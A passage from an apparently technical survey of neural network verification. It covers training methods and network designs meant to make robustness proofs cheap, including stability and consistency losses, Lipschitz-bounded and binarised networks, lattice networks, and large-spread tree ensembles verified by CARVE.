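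Such ratios are a poor guide to how many inputs end up with a proof. The MNIST test used 200 images, so a factor of 76 means the verifier proved at most two of them for the original network. The paper's subtitle refers to "hard robustness guarantees", but the conditions apply to individual validation inputs, not to all the points around them, so a verifier still has to prove local robustness afterwards. The paper compares its method with other pruning methods rather than with certified training, and its largest networks have six layers of 500 neurons.

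### Keeping neurons consistent without computing bounds

The stability loss depends on bounds for a particular ε, and those bounds get looser with depth. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't use bounds. For each training example x, it uses gradient steps, as an attack does, to search for an allowed input x′ at which the neurons' behavior differs most from their behavior at x. It then trains the network to reduce that difference.

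Because a count of the neurons that switch on or off between x and x′ has no useful gradient, Liu and colleagues use a substitute in the loss. They compare each layer's list of weighted sums at x with its list at x′ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They give more weight to layers with fewer neurons and add a penalty if the network's output probabilities change.

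Cosine similarity is a rough substitute. If two neurons have sums of 3 and 0.1 at x, and 3 and −0.1 at x′, the second neuron has switched off, but the similarity is 0.998. The search may also miss the worst x′. The method can therefore overlook unstable neurons, whereas interval bounds tend to count too many.

Liu and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to verify their networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with a limit of two minutes per image. They trained every network for ε = 0.3 and then verified it at three values of ε. The table gives results for their largest network, which has 1.9 million parameters. Madry's method and TRADES are standard forms of adversarial training.

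| Training | Standard accuracy | Proved at ε = 0.1 | Proved at ε = 0.2 | Proved at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Madry | 99.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stability loss | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Stability loss, then consistency added | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

At ε = 0.2, consistency training raised the share of proofs from at most 2.3% to 46.3%, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. At ε = 0.3 it gave no proofs, although 52.5% of the neurons were stable. Combining it with the stability loss worked much better than either alone, but lowered standard accuracy by 2.8 and 3.5 points on the two smaller networks.

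Liu and colleagues' baseline for the stability loss looks weak. On a network of about the size that Xiao and colleagues used, they report that the loss led to proofs for 3.9% of images at ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues had reported 80.68% six years earlier with an older verifier. The baseline has a higher standard accuracy (99.2% against 97.3%), so it may have put less weight on stability or left out the penalty on weights and the pruning. Consistency training alone reached 47.4% on this network, still well below the original result, though the original training lowered standard accuracy by about 1.5 points.

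Liu and colleagues used a current verifier but did not compare against certified training. They object that it is slow and can have unstable gradients. But plain interval training certified 86.8% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 in experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, while the best result for consistency training alone is 60.1%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

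Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 by using networks with similar standard accuracy. Consistency training led to the most proofs in this comparison, and up to 80.1% of the neurons in their largest CIFAR-10 network were stable.

They also describe two related ways to remove unstable neurons. Linearity grafting (2022) replaces them with linear ones, and bias shaping (2024) shifts their biases during training until they are stable.

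### Shrinking the whole set of outputs

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) introduced set-based training, which computes a zonotope that contains every output the network can produce for the allowed inputs, and trains the network to make that zonotope small. The method doesn't count unstable neurons, but it still favours stable ones, because a zonotope passes through a stable neuron exactly, while an unstable neuron adds an approximation error that makes the zonotope larger.

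Suppose the zonotope for two class scores has centre (2, 1) and generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.2). The margin between the scores is 1 at the centre. The first generator moves both scores equally, so it leaves the margin unchanged, and the second changes the margin by at most 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.6, which proves robustness without splitting. Separate intervals for the two scores would allow a margin as low as −0.4.

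DiffAI had already used zonotopes in training, but only to find the worst output, where it computed a single gradient. Set-based training gives every output in the zonotope its own gradient. One part of this gradient moves the whole set towards the correct answer, and another part pulls each output towards the centre, which shrinks the set. The loss balances moving the set against shrinking it.

Koller and colleagues report that their networks perform competitively with those from other robust training methods and that fast, polynomial-time algorithms can verify them. The second claim is weaker than it may sound, because computing one zonotope takes polynomial time for any ReLU network but, as with interval propagation, may not give a proof. These networks are easy to bound on many inputs but not provably easy to verify.

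The same group has since applied the method to control. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses it to train barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Koller, Ladner, Althoff and Manuel Wendl have also extended the method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error.

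### The CORA benchmark

The 2026 competition for network verifiers included a benchmark that compares training methods directly. The team behind the verifier CORA, which includes the inventors of set-based training, trained one architecture with seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons on each of three image datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10), using ordinary training, interval training and set-based training. The benchmark has nine networks and 180 instances, and it allows only 30 seconds per instance to reward quick verification.

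α,β-CROWN solved 152 of the 180 instances, with 25 proofs and 127 counterexamples. At least 71% of the instances therefore concern inputs on which the network isn't robust, and the benchmark mostly tests how well verifiers find counterexamples. Even if all 28 unsolved instances were robust, the networks would be robust on only 53 of the 180.

The few proofs were mostly easy. The baseline SuperSimple and CORA each found 21 of them, but on the CIFAR-100 benchmark SuperSimple found none of the 127 proofs that α,β-CROWN produced. This difference would be expected if interval and set-based training make bounds tighter. However, the comparison is weak evidence because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excluded images that basic linear bounds could verify.

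Ladner and colleagues publish a result for each instance, but they list the instances by number and don't say which network each one uses. The results are very uneven across the list, as these figures show for Vibecheck, which solved as many instances as α,β-CROWN.

| Instances in the published order | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Next 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
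| Last 60 | 5 | 48 | 7 |

If the list is sorted by training method, the method makes a great difference. If it is sorted by dataset, the differences may arise only because some images are harder to classify robustly. The published totals therefore don't show whether set-based training beats interval training. The benchmark also has no networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP, so it can't show how set-based training compares with the strongest certified training.

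### The same function in a harder form

Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, deliberately makes stable neurons unstable. Given a network and a property, it produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify.

The neuron from the start of this section shows how such a rewrite can work. At ε = 0.1 its weighted sum z ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. For every value of z,

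z = 0.6 + ReLU(z − 0.6) − ReLU(0.6 − z).

Two new neurons can therefore compute the right-hand side and pass the result to the original ReLU without changing the output for any input. But z − 0.6 ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, so both new neurons are unstable, where before there was one stable neuron. The linear bounds were exact before, but now they only place the result between z − 0.15 and z + 0.15. Repeating this for many neurons loosens the bounds throughout the network and gives the verifier many more cases to check.

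How hard a network is to verify thus depends on how it represents a function as well as on the function itself. Training could therefore, in principle, make a network easier to verify without losing accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suspected a similar explanation for their results on MNIST, namely that most networks have more neurons than they need, so training can simplify them with little loss of accuracy. Robustness alone can't make a network easy to verify, since the rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original.

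The competition's Relusplitter benchmark has 120 instances, some with original networks from earlier competitions and some with rewritten networks, which get three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples, so the rewrites did not stop the best verifiers from solving every instance. The other verifiers' proofs ranged from 90 for ACT down to 9 for n2v, but seven of the nine verifiers that scored on the benchmark found all 24 counterexamples. This fits how the tool works, because attacks use the network's outputs, which the rewrite leaves unchanged, while proofs depend on bounds for every neuron. The totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't measure how much harder the rewriting made verification.

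### Few unstable neurons on average is not a guarantee

The gains from all these methods were measured on test images, and none of the methods has a proved polynomial bound. The best MNIST network in the first table still has an average of 101 unstable neurons, which allows 2¹⁰¹ cases, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The verifier usually finishes in half a second because its bounds exclude nearly all of these cases, but the training doesn't guarantee that they always will.

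The share of stable neurons also falls as the perturbation budget ε grows. In the largest MNIST network that Liu and colleagues trained for consistency alone, it was 92.1% at ε = 0.1 and 68.7% at ε = 0.2.

No training method can make every neuron in a nonlinear network stable around every input. A neuron's weighted sum changes continuously with the input, so if the neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, the sum must cross zero somewhere between them. Around any input where it crosses zero, the neuron is unstable for every ε above 0. Only neurons that never switch are stable around every input, and a network made entirely of them is linear. A guarantee could therefore only limit how many neurons are unstable around the same input, and none of the losses described here enforces such a limit.

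## Network designs chosen for cheap verification

Certified training and the stability losses start from an ordinary ReLU network and influence its weights during training. Another line of work changes the network's design so that it can be verified quickly. Researchers have tried at least four such designs. One of them, the Lipschitz-bounded network, allows a fast but incomplete check, which may return no verdict on an input where the network is robust. The other three aim at fast complete verification, but only two-level lattice networks have a proved polynomial bound on verification time, and it holds only under restrictive conditions.

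| Design | What the check returns | Proved running time |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | proof or no verdict | about one run of the network |
| Binarised network | proof or counterexample | no polynomial bound |
| Logic-gate network | proof or counterexample | no polynomial bound |
| Two-level lattice network | proof or counterexample | polynomial in the network's size if the number of inputs is fixed |

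### The margin certificate

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let F(x) be the list of class scores. In the L2 norm, the condition is

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for all x and δ.

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the top score by a and the runner-up's score by b. The margin between them changes by a − b. Since a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖)², the margin can shrink by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, which happens when the top score falls by as much as the other rises. The same limit applies to every other class, so the classification cannot change as long as

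‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. This proves that the classification is stable at ε = 36/255 (0.141), a common budget for these networks. It does not settle whether the classification is stable at ε = 72/255 (0.282). The check needs only the scores from one run of the network. For L∞ budgets, L is measured in that norm and the margin is divided by 2 instead of √2.

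Every ReLU network is L-Lipschitz for some L, but nobody knows the exact value for a typical trained network, and the easy estimate, the product of the layers' gains, is far too high. A layer's gain is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For example, if one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a gain of 2, so the estimate is L = 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true value is 1. The certified radius is then a quarter of what it could be, and with ten such pairs it would be about a million times too small.

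Designers avoid this loss by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every gain is then exactly 1, so multiplying the gains introduces no slack between linear layers. Brau and colleagues classify these methods by where the constraint enters. Parseval networks (2017) add a penalty to the loss, which makes the matrices nearly orthogonal. Most later methods compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or at least one with a gain of no more than 1. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a two-by-two matrix, this is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. In the newest approach, the optimiser enforces the constraint by moving from one orthogonal matrix to another.

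Even when L is known, small margins give a small certified radius. In an ordinary network, multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but L grows by the same factor and the radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary residual network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 can remove it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. With L held at 1, training can enlarge the radius only by separating the classes better. A common loss encourages this by subtracting √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the correct class has to lead by the margin required for the certificate.

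### How accurate Lipschitz-bounded networks have become

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents what appear to be the largest and most accurate networks of this kind, with up to two billion parameters. Each block mixes the channels (the values stored for each position in the image) with orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one position and takes the absolute value of others. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. The shift replaces the usual convolution because of a result that Hu and colleagues prove. A convolution that treats each channel separately preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. At every training step, the optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, using a short approximation of the matrix exponential. Once per pass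 through the data, it resets the matrix to the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for L2 budgets. Cayley and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded designs from 2021 and 2025, and "generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
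| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At the largest budget, the generated images add 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy, while moving from BRONet to a LipNeXt more than seven times its size adds 1.3 points. LipNeXt mainly improves standard accuracy, which is now close to that of an ordinary residual network from 2015. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

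These figures can be roughly compared with the L∞ results for certified training by converting the L∞ budget to an L2 size. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a change with an L2 size of 2/255 × √3072, or about 111/255. A certificate at 108/255 therefore covers almost every change allowed by an L∞ budget of 2/255, as well as larger changes to a few numbers. LipNeXt has such a certificate for 55.8% of the test images and a standard accuracy of 92.7%. The best MTL-IBP network in the 2026 competition certified 66.04% at the L∞ budget, with a standard accuracy of 83.54%. Neither network is better on both measures, and the comparison favours LipNeXt somewhat because it had the extra images. However, checking LipNeXt takes one run of the network per image, whereas verifying the MTL-IBP network takes branch and bound, which sometimes ran out of time. A certificate at the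 smaller budget of 36/255 is much weaker, because it doesn't cover changing every number by 1/255, which has an L2 size of about 55/255.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network with two billion parameters has a standard accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. An ordinary residual network with about 25 million parameters classifies roughly 76% correctly. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size consists of 150,528 numbers, and a budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change at most 36², or 1,296, of them by one step each. The certified accuracy at this budget is only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of BRONet, which reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images. A version of the larger network trained for ε = 1 has a standard accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network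 it was compared against.

### What the certificate leaves open

The Lipschitz condition doesn't make complete verification easier. Dividing all of a network's scores by L reduces its Lipschitz constant to at most 1 without changing how it classifies any input. Each hard network from the NP-hardness proofs therefore has a 1-Lipschitz version that is equally hard to verify exactly. The margins of these rescaled networks are so small that their certificates are almost useless, so a known L needs to be combined with training for large margins.

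The 1-Lipschitz condition needn't reduce accuracy in principle. For any two-class problem, the score can be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and the certificate based on it equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They know of no such proof for several outputs, and training may not find a good network even if one exists. More data helps, but in one study they cite, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

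Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a small change can have an ever larger effect as the inputs grow. Researchers have built modified versions that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Software errors can also invalidate the certificate. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's gain, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If the true L is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, the reported radius is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis of the software for GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method from 2021. In one case it covered, the software reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at ε = 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more images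 than this figure allows. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant is valid also depends on the accuracy of the arithmetic.

### Binarised networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1 and the output of each hidden neuron to 0 or 1. Whether a neuron outputs 1 then depends only on how many of its inputs have the value that favors a 1. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when a + b − c ≥ 1 needs at least two of the statements "a = 1", "b = 1" and "c = 0" to be true.

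A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical constraints, can verify such a network. The constraints describe the network, the allowed inputs and a wrong classification. A solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at the input being checked. Because the constraints involve only counting, floating-point rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

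The solver alternates between trying a value for a variable and deriving what follows from it. For example, if the neuron above outputs 1 and a is false, then b must be true and c false. Standard solvers accept only "or" clauses, and translating a count into clauses requires many extra variables. Jia and Rinard modified a solver to handle counts directly, which made it more than a hundred times faster. They also round each pixel value before it enters the network. Rounding to multiples of 2ε leaves a pixel with at most two possible values within the budget, so one true-or-false variable can represent it.

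Binary weights and outputs alone don't make a network quick to verify, so these networks also needed special training. One part of the training spreads the zero weights evenly across the layers. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, this gave an average solving time of 0.002 seconds, compared with 756 seconds for an older method that set about as many weights to zero but kept most of the weights in the convolutional layers. Another part penalises high thresholds, because a neuron that needs only a few true statements is easier for the solver to settle early. For a larger network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the penalty cut the average time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds. It also lowered standard accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17% and raised accuracy under attack from 15.32% to 24.69%.

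The table compares the larger binarised networks with the small real-valued networks that Xiao and colleagues trained to have stable neurons. All budgets use the L∞ norm, and times are averages per image.

| Data and budget | Binarised: standard / certified | Time | Real-valued: standard / certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% / 91.68% | 0.11 s | 98.68% / 94.33% | 5.5 s |
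| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% / 77.59% | 0.12 s | 97.33% / 80.68% | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% / 30.49% | 0.18 s | 61.12% / 45.93% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% / 22.55% | 0.18 s | 40.45% / 20.27% | 61 s |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster than for real-valued networks with the same layout. Jia and Rinard took the times for real-valued networks from the earlier publication, and verifiers for those networks have improved a great deal since. The accuracy gap has also widened because the MTL-IBP networks from the 2026 competition have much higher certified accuracy at both CIFAR-10 budgets, though they use a different architecture.

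The solver finished on every test image within two minutes, so the certified accuracy of each binarised network is the exact share of inputs on which it is robust. Comparing this with accuracy under attack shows how far attacks overstate robustness. With one training method, a network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 22.79% accuracy under attack, but only 11.13% of the images were robust. The gradient of a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 is zero almost everywhere, so an attack has to follow a substitute gradient. Jia and Rinard chose a better substitute and trained on some of the verifier's counterexamples, which raised accuracy under attack to 26.41% and the share of robust images to 22.55%.

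No polynomial bound guarantees these running times. A binarised neuron can represent a clause of a 3-SAT formula, for example by outputting 1 when at least one of "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" is true. One further neuron can test whether all the clauses are true, so binarised networks can represent any 3-SAT formula. They can do so even with few non-zero weights per clause and the lowest possible thresholds, the properties that the training encourages.

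The traffic-sign classifiers fit this pattern. No verifier in the 2026 competition produced a proof for them. They are three binarised networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and Ladner and colleagues describe no robust training for them. The most accurate recognises 96.45% of German signs. More recent work, such as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), focuses on making the solver's conclusions independently checkable.

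### Logic-gate networks

A logic-gate network replaces each neuron with one of the 16 possible gates that have two true-or-false inputs and one output, such as AND or XOR. The designer fixes the wiring at random, and training chooses the gates. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16, so its output is a number between 0 and 1 and training can use gradients. Afterwards, each mixture becomes a single gate. The last layer has a block of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most 1s.

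Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, verified a different kind of property from local robustness. Global robustness concerns all pairs of similar inputs, including those that appear in no dataset. No classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy it without an exception, because somewhere two neighbouring inputs fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary. They therefore require agreement only when the network is confident about one of the two:

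if x and x′ are similar and the confidence at x exceeds κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

Confidence is the winning block's share of all the 1s in the last layer. If one class has 90 and the other has 30, confidence is 0.75. For global fairness, two inputs count as similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The verifier uses a SAT solver on two copies of the network to search for a pair that breaks the rule. By repeating this for different confidence thresholds κ, it finds the approximate confidence above which no such pair exists.

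The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and Kresse and colleagues trained them on five small tables of personal data. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than a set amount, accuracy was about 83%, compared with about 75% for always choosing the larger class. The solver found the fairness threshold for every network within eight hours, except for those on German Credit with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit has only 1,000 rows, but it has 16 features, the most of the five datasets. Enlarging the last layer slowed verification far more than enlarging the earlier ones, because a larger last layer allows more possible confidence values.

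Some of these guarantees hold only because they cover no predictions. On Adult, no input reached the threshold when the numerical features could move by four or five steps. Kresse and colleagues checked for this, unlike an earlier study of ordinary networks. They don't report certified accuracy at a given perturbation size, so their results can't be ranked against those for image classifiers. Other researchers have trained logic-gate networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Kresse and colleagues left complex image tasks to future work.

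In the worst case, these networks are as hard to verify as binarised ones. A 3-SAT formula consists of "and", "or" and "not", so a network of gates can compute it directly.

### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes a function of the form

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) ),

where ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N are linear functions and each of the M sets sⱼ selects some of them. ReLU neurons can compute maxima and minima, so this is a ReLU network with a particular layout. Every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces has such a form, and the layout therefore doesn't limit which functions ReLU networks can represent.

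To find out whether f(x) = max(min(x, 2 − x), x − 3) can exceed 0.8 for x between 0 and 4, a verifier can check each group inside the maximum separately, since the maximum exceeds 0.8 exactly when at least one group does. The first group, min(x, 2 − x), exceeds 0.8 when both x and 2 − x do, for example at x = 1. In general, this takes about one linear program per group, plus a few more to handle strict inequalities.

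Finding out whether f can fall below −0.4 is harder, because every group must then contain at least one function below −0.4. Here that means x − 3 < −0.4 together with either x < −0.4 or 2 − x < −0.4, and x = 2.5 satisfies it. With M groups of two functions each, there are 2ᴹ combinations to try. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, avoid this by using geometry. The N equations ℓᵢ(x) = −0.4 cut a space with n inputs into at most

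C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N functions. Within a region, each function stays on one side of the threshold, so the verifier can go through the regions instead of the combinations.

Fast BATLLNN's running time is at most proportional to M · Nⁿ⁺³/n! times the time needed to solve one linear program. This is polynomial in N and M, and so in the number of neurons, as long as the number of inputs, n, is fixed. For N = 64, there are at most 2,081 regions with two inputs, about 8.3 million with five, and about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ with 30. Fast BATLLNN can only check whether each output stays within its own range. Comparing the scores of several classes requires the more general algorithm from *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020). Its running-time bound grows with M · N²ⁿ⁺³ and is polynomial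 only if the number of outputs and the sets of allowed inputs and outputs are also fixed.

The number of inputs has to be fixed for only one of the two checks. Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether f can exceed a threshold, for any number of inputs. Deciding whether f can fall below a threshold is NP-hard when the number of inputs may grow, because f can encode a logical formula, with one group per clause and xᵢ > ½ meaning that xᵢ is true. For example, the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes the group min(½ − x₁, x₂ − ½, ½ − x₃), which is negative exactly when the clause is true. The maximum over all the clauses is then negative for some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If a two-class network outputs class A for positive scores and class B for negative ones, proofs are therefore easy in any dimension for inputs in class B but not for inputs in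 class A.

The bound also depends on the size of the lattice network, which may be much larger than another network that computes the same function. A lattice network needs a separate ℓᵢ for each distinct linear function among the pieces. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that converting some deep networks therefore takes exponentially many neurons.

Fast BATLLNN settled all 240 test problems within 17 seconds on four processor cores. The general verifiers nnenum, PeregriNN and α,β-CROWN settled 193, 186 and 153 of them, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The networks had up to 16,384 neurons but only two inputs, and their weights were random. The general verifiers also ran on a less efficient version of each network, because most of them could not read the original layout. On networks with 64 linear functions and up to 30 inputs, Fast BATLLNN still finished every problem, although there could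 be too many regions to list. Ferlez and colleagues suspect this is because of how they generated the networks. The search can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. With 15 inputs and more linear functions, some runs timed out.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved every instance of the competition's lattice benchmark, which uses some of the same two-input networks. General verifiers have therefore caught up on these networks, but the benchmark doesn't test how verification scales with the number of inputs. These experiments involve no trained classifiers, so there is no certified accuracy to compare with the other designs. Ferlez and Shoukry intend the design mainly for controllers, which often have few inputs. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses it to compute which states a linear system can reach under such a controller.

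## 2023: tree ensembles trained so that verification takes polynomial time

Two-level lattice networks have a polynomial bound on verification time only if the number of inputs is fixed. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues, at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, found a class of tree ensembles with a polynomial bound for any number of features, and wrote an algorithm to train them. They call the general approach verifiable learning, meaning training that produces only models from a restricted class known to be efficiently verifiable. In their conference talk that November, they said they first looked for what makes verification NP-hard and then restricted the shape of the model to exclude it.

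### Why checking trees one at a time fails

Their example is the ensemble described earlier, in which three trees vote on x₁ with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. At x₁ = 11 with ε = 2, an attacker can fool the first tree or the second, but not both at once. A program that checked each tree separately would find that a majority can be fooled, and would wrongly report that the ensemble is not robust. The two attacks can't be combined because one lowers x₁ and the other raises it. Adding the two changes leaves x₁ at about 11, where every tree votes correctly.

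Checking each tree separately can also make an ensemble look more robust than it is. Suppose two of the three trees vote +1 when x₁ > 10 and nothing fools the third. At x₁ = 11, lowering x₁ by 1 fools both of the first two trees, so an attacker needs an L1 budget of only 1. A program that added up the changes needed to fool each tree separately would compute a budget of 2.

Both errors occur because different trees have thresholds that are close together on the same feature. The thresholds 12 and 17 in the original example are far enough apart to avoid this problem when ε = 2. An attacker can cross only 12 from x₁ = 14, only 17 from x₁ = 16, and neither from x₁ = 15.

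### The large-spread condition

An ensemble is large-spread for a budget ε if

|v − v′| > 2ε

for every two thresholds v and v′ that belong to different trees and test the same feature. Thresholds within a single tree may be as close together as training makes them.

The factor of 2 is needed because an attacker can move a feature across both v and v′ only if its original value lies within ε of each, which means v and v′ are at most 2ε apart. In a large-spread ensemble, therefore, changing a feature within the budget can affect the path through at most one tree. The smallest attacks on different trees always change different features, so an attacker can combine them without interference.

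Because the changes don't overlap, their sizes are easy to combine. If the smallest attacks on two trees have sizes 0.3 and 0.4, the combined attack has size 0.7 in the L1 norm, 0.5 in the L2 norm (the square root of 0.09 + 0.16) and 0.4 in the L∞ norm (the larger of the two). Under an L0 limit, the attacker may change a feature by any amount and so cross every threshold on it. This requires a much stricter condition, that no two trees share a feature.

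Anyone can check whether an ensemble is large-spread by comparing its thresholds, without looking at any input. The property therefore holds around every input. This is the main difference from training a network to have few unstable neurons, because the number of unstable neurons varies from one input to the next. An ensemble that is large-spread for ε is also large-spread for every smaller budget.

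### The verification algorithm

Calzavara and colleagues built a verifier called CARVE for these ensembles. For an ensemble with an odd number m of trees, a majority is (m + 1)/2 trees. CARVE takes an input and its correct class and proceeds as follows:

1. For each tree, it finds the smallest change within the budget that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. The cost is 0 if the tree is already wrong. Some trees have no such change.
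2. If fewer than a majority of the trees can be fooled, the ensemble is robust at this input.
3. Otherwise, it sorts the costs, combines the smallest ones for a majority of the trees, and compares the result with ε. If the result is at most ε, an attack exists. If it is larger, the ensemble is robust.

Suppose there are five trees and ε = 1. Three trees can be fooled by perturbations of size 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the other two cannot be fooled by any perturbation of size at most ε. The attacker must fool all three. The combined perturbation has size 1.2 in the L1 norm, so the ensemble is robust. Its size is about 0.71 in the L2 norm and 0.5 in the L∞ norm, so an attack exists in both cases. Under the L∞ norm, the third step always finds an attack, because the combined size is the largest of the individual sizes, which are all at most ε. The verifier then only has to count the trees that can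 be fooled.

The verdict is exact, so CARVE is a complete verifier. Any successful attack must fool a majority of the trees, and under the large-spread condition the attack splits by feature into separate parts, one for each fooled tree. Each part is at least as large as the smallest attack that fools its tree, so no successful attack can be smaller than the combination that CARVE computes.

For the first step, CARVE uses the one-pass method for single trees described earlier, extended from the L∞ norm to the other norms. For an ensemble with N nodes in total, all the passes take O(N) time and sorting the costs takes O(m log m), which gives

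O(N + m log m)

for each input. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes. Choosing one leaf from each of its trees can be done in up to 64¹⁰¹ ways, or about 10¹⁸², but CARVE never has to consider these combinations.

### Training a large-spread ensemble

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues started from random forests, in which each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and the trees vote. On their datasets, any two trees from such a forest violated the large-spread condition, because the trees relied on the same important features and often learned the same thresholds.

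Training a very large forest and then searching it for a large-spread subset of trees is hard in general, because Calzavara and colleagues proved that deciding whether a forest contains such a subset of a given size is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network of points contains s points that are all linked to one another. They build one tree for each point, give two trees a common feature exactly when their points are not linked, and use the same threshold everywhere. A large-spread subset of s trees then corresponds to s points that are all linked to one another.

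Training is therefore hard in the worst case, even though verification is not. Hardness matters less in training than in verification, because training happens once and can use a method that sometimes misses the best answer. A poor choice of trees may lower accuracy, but it can't lead to a false proof, because the proof depends only on whether the finished ensemble satisfies the condition.

The training program, LSE, first trains a random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed and picks one tree at random. It then repeatedly adds the tree that has the fewest features in conflict with the trees already chosen. To remove a conflict between two thresholds, it lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by the same random amount. Since this can create new conflicts, LSE goes through the ensemble again, for up to 100 or 500 rounds. If conflicts remain, it discards the new tree.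 If it runs out of trees before the ensemble is complete, training fails and returns no model.

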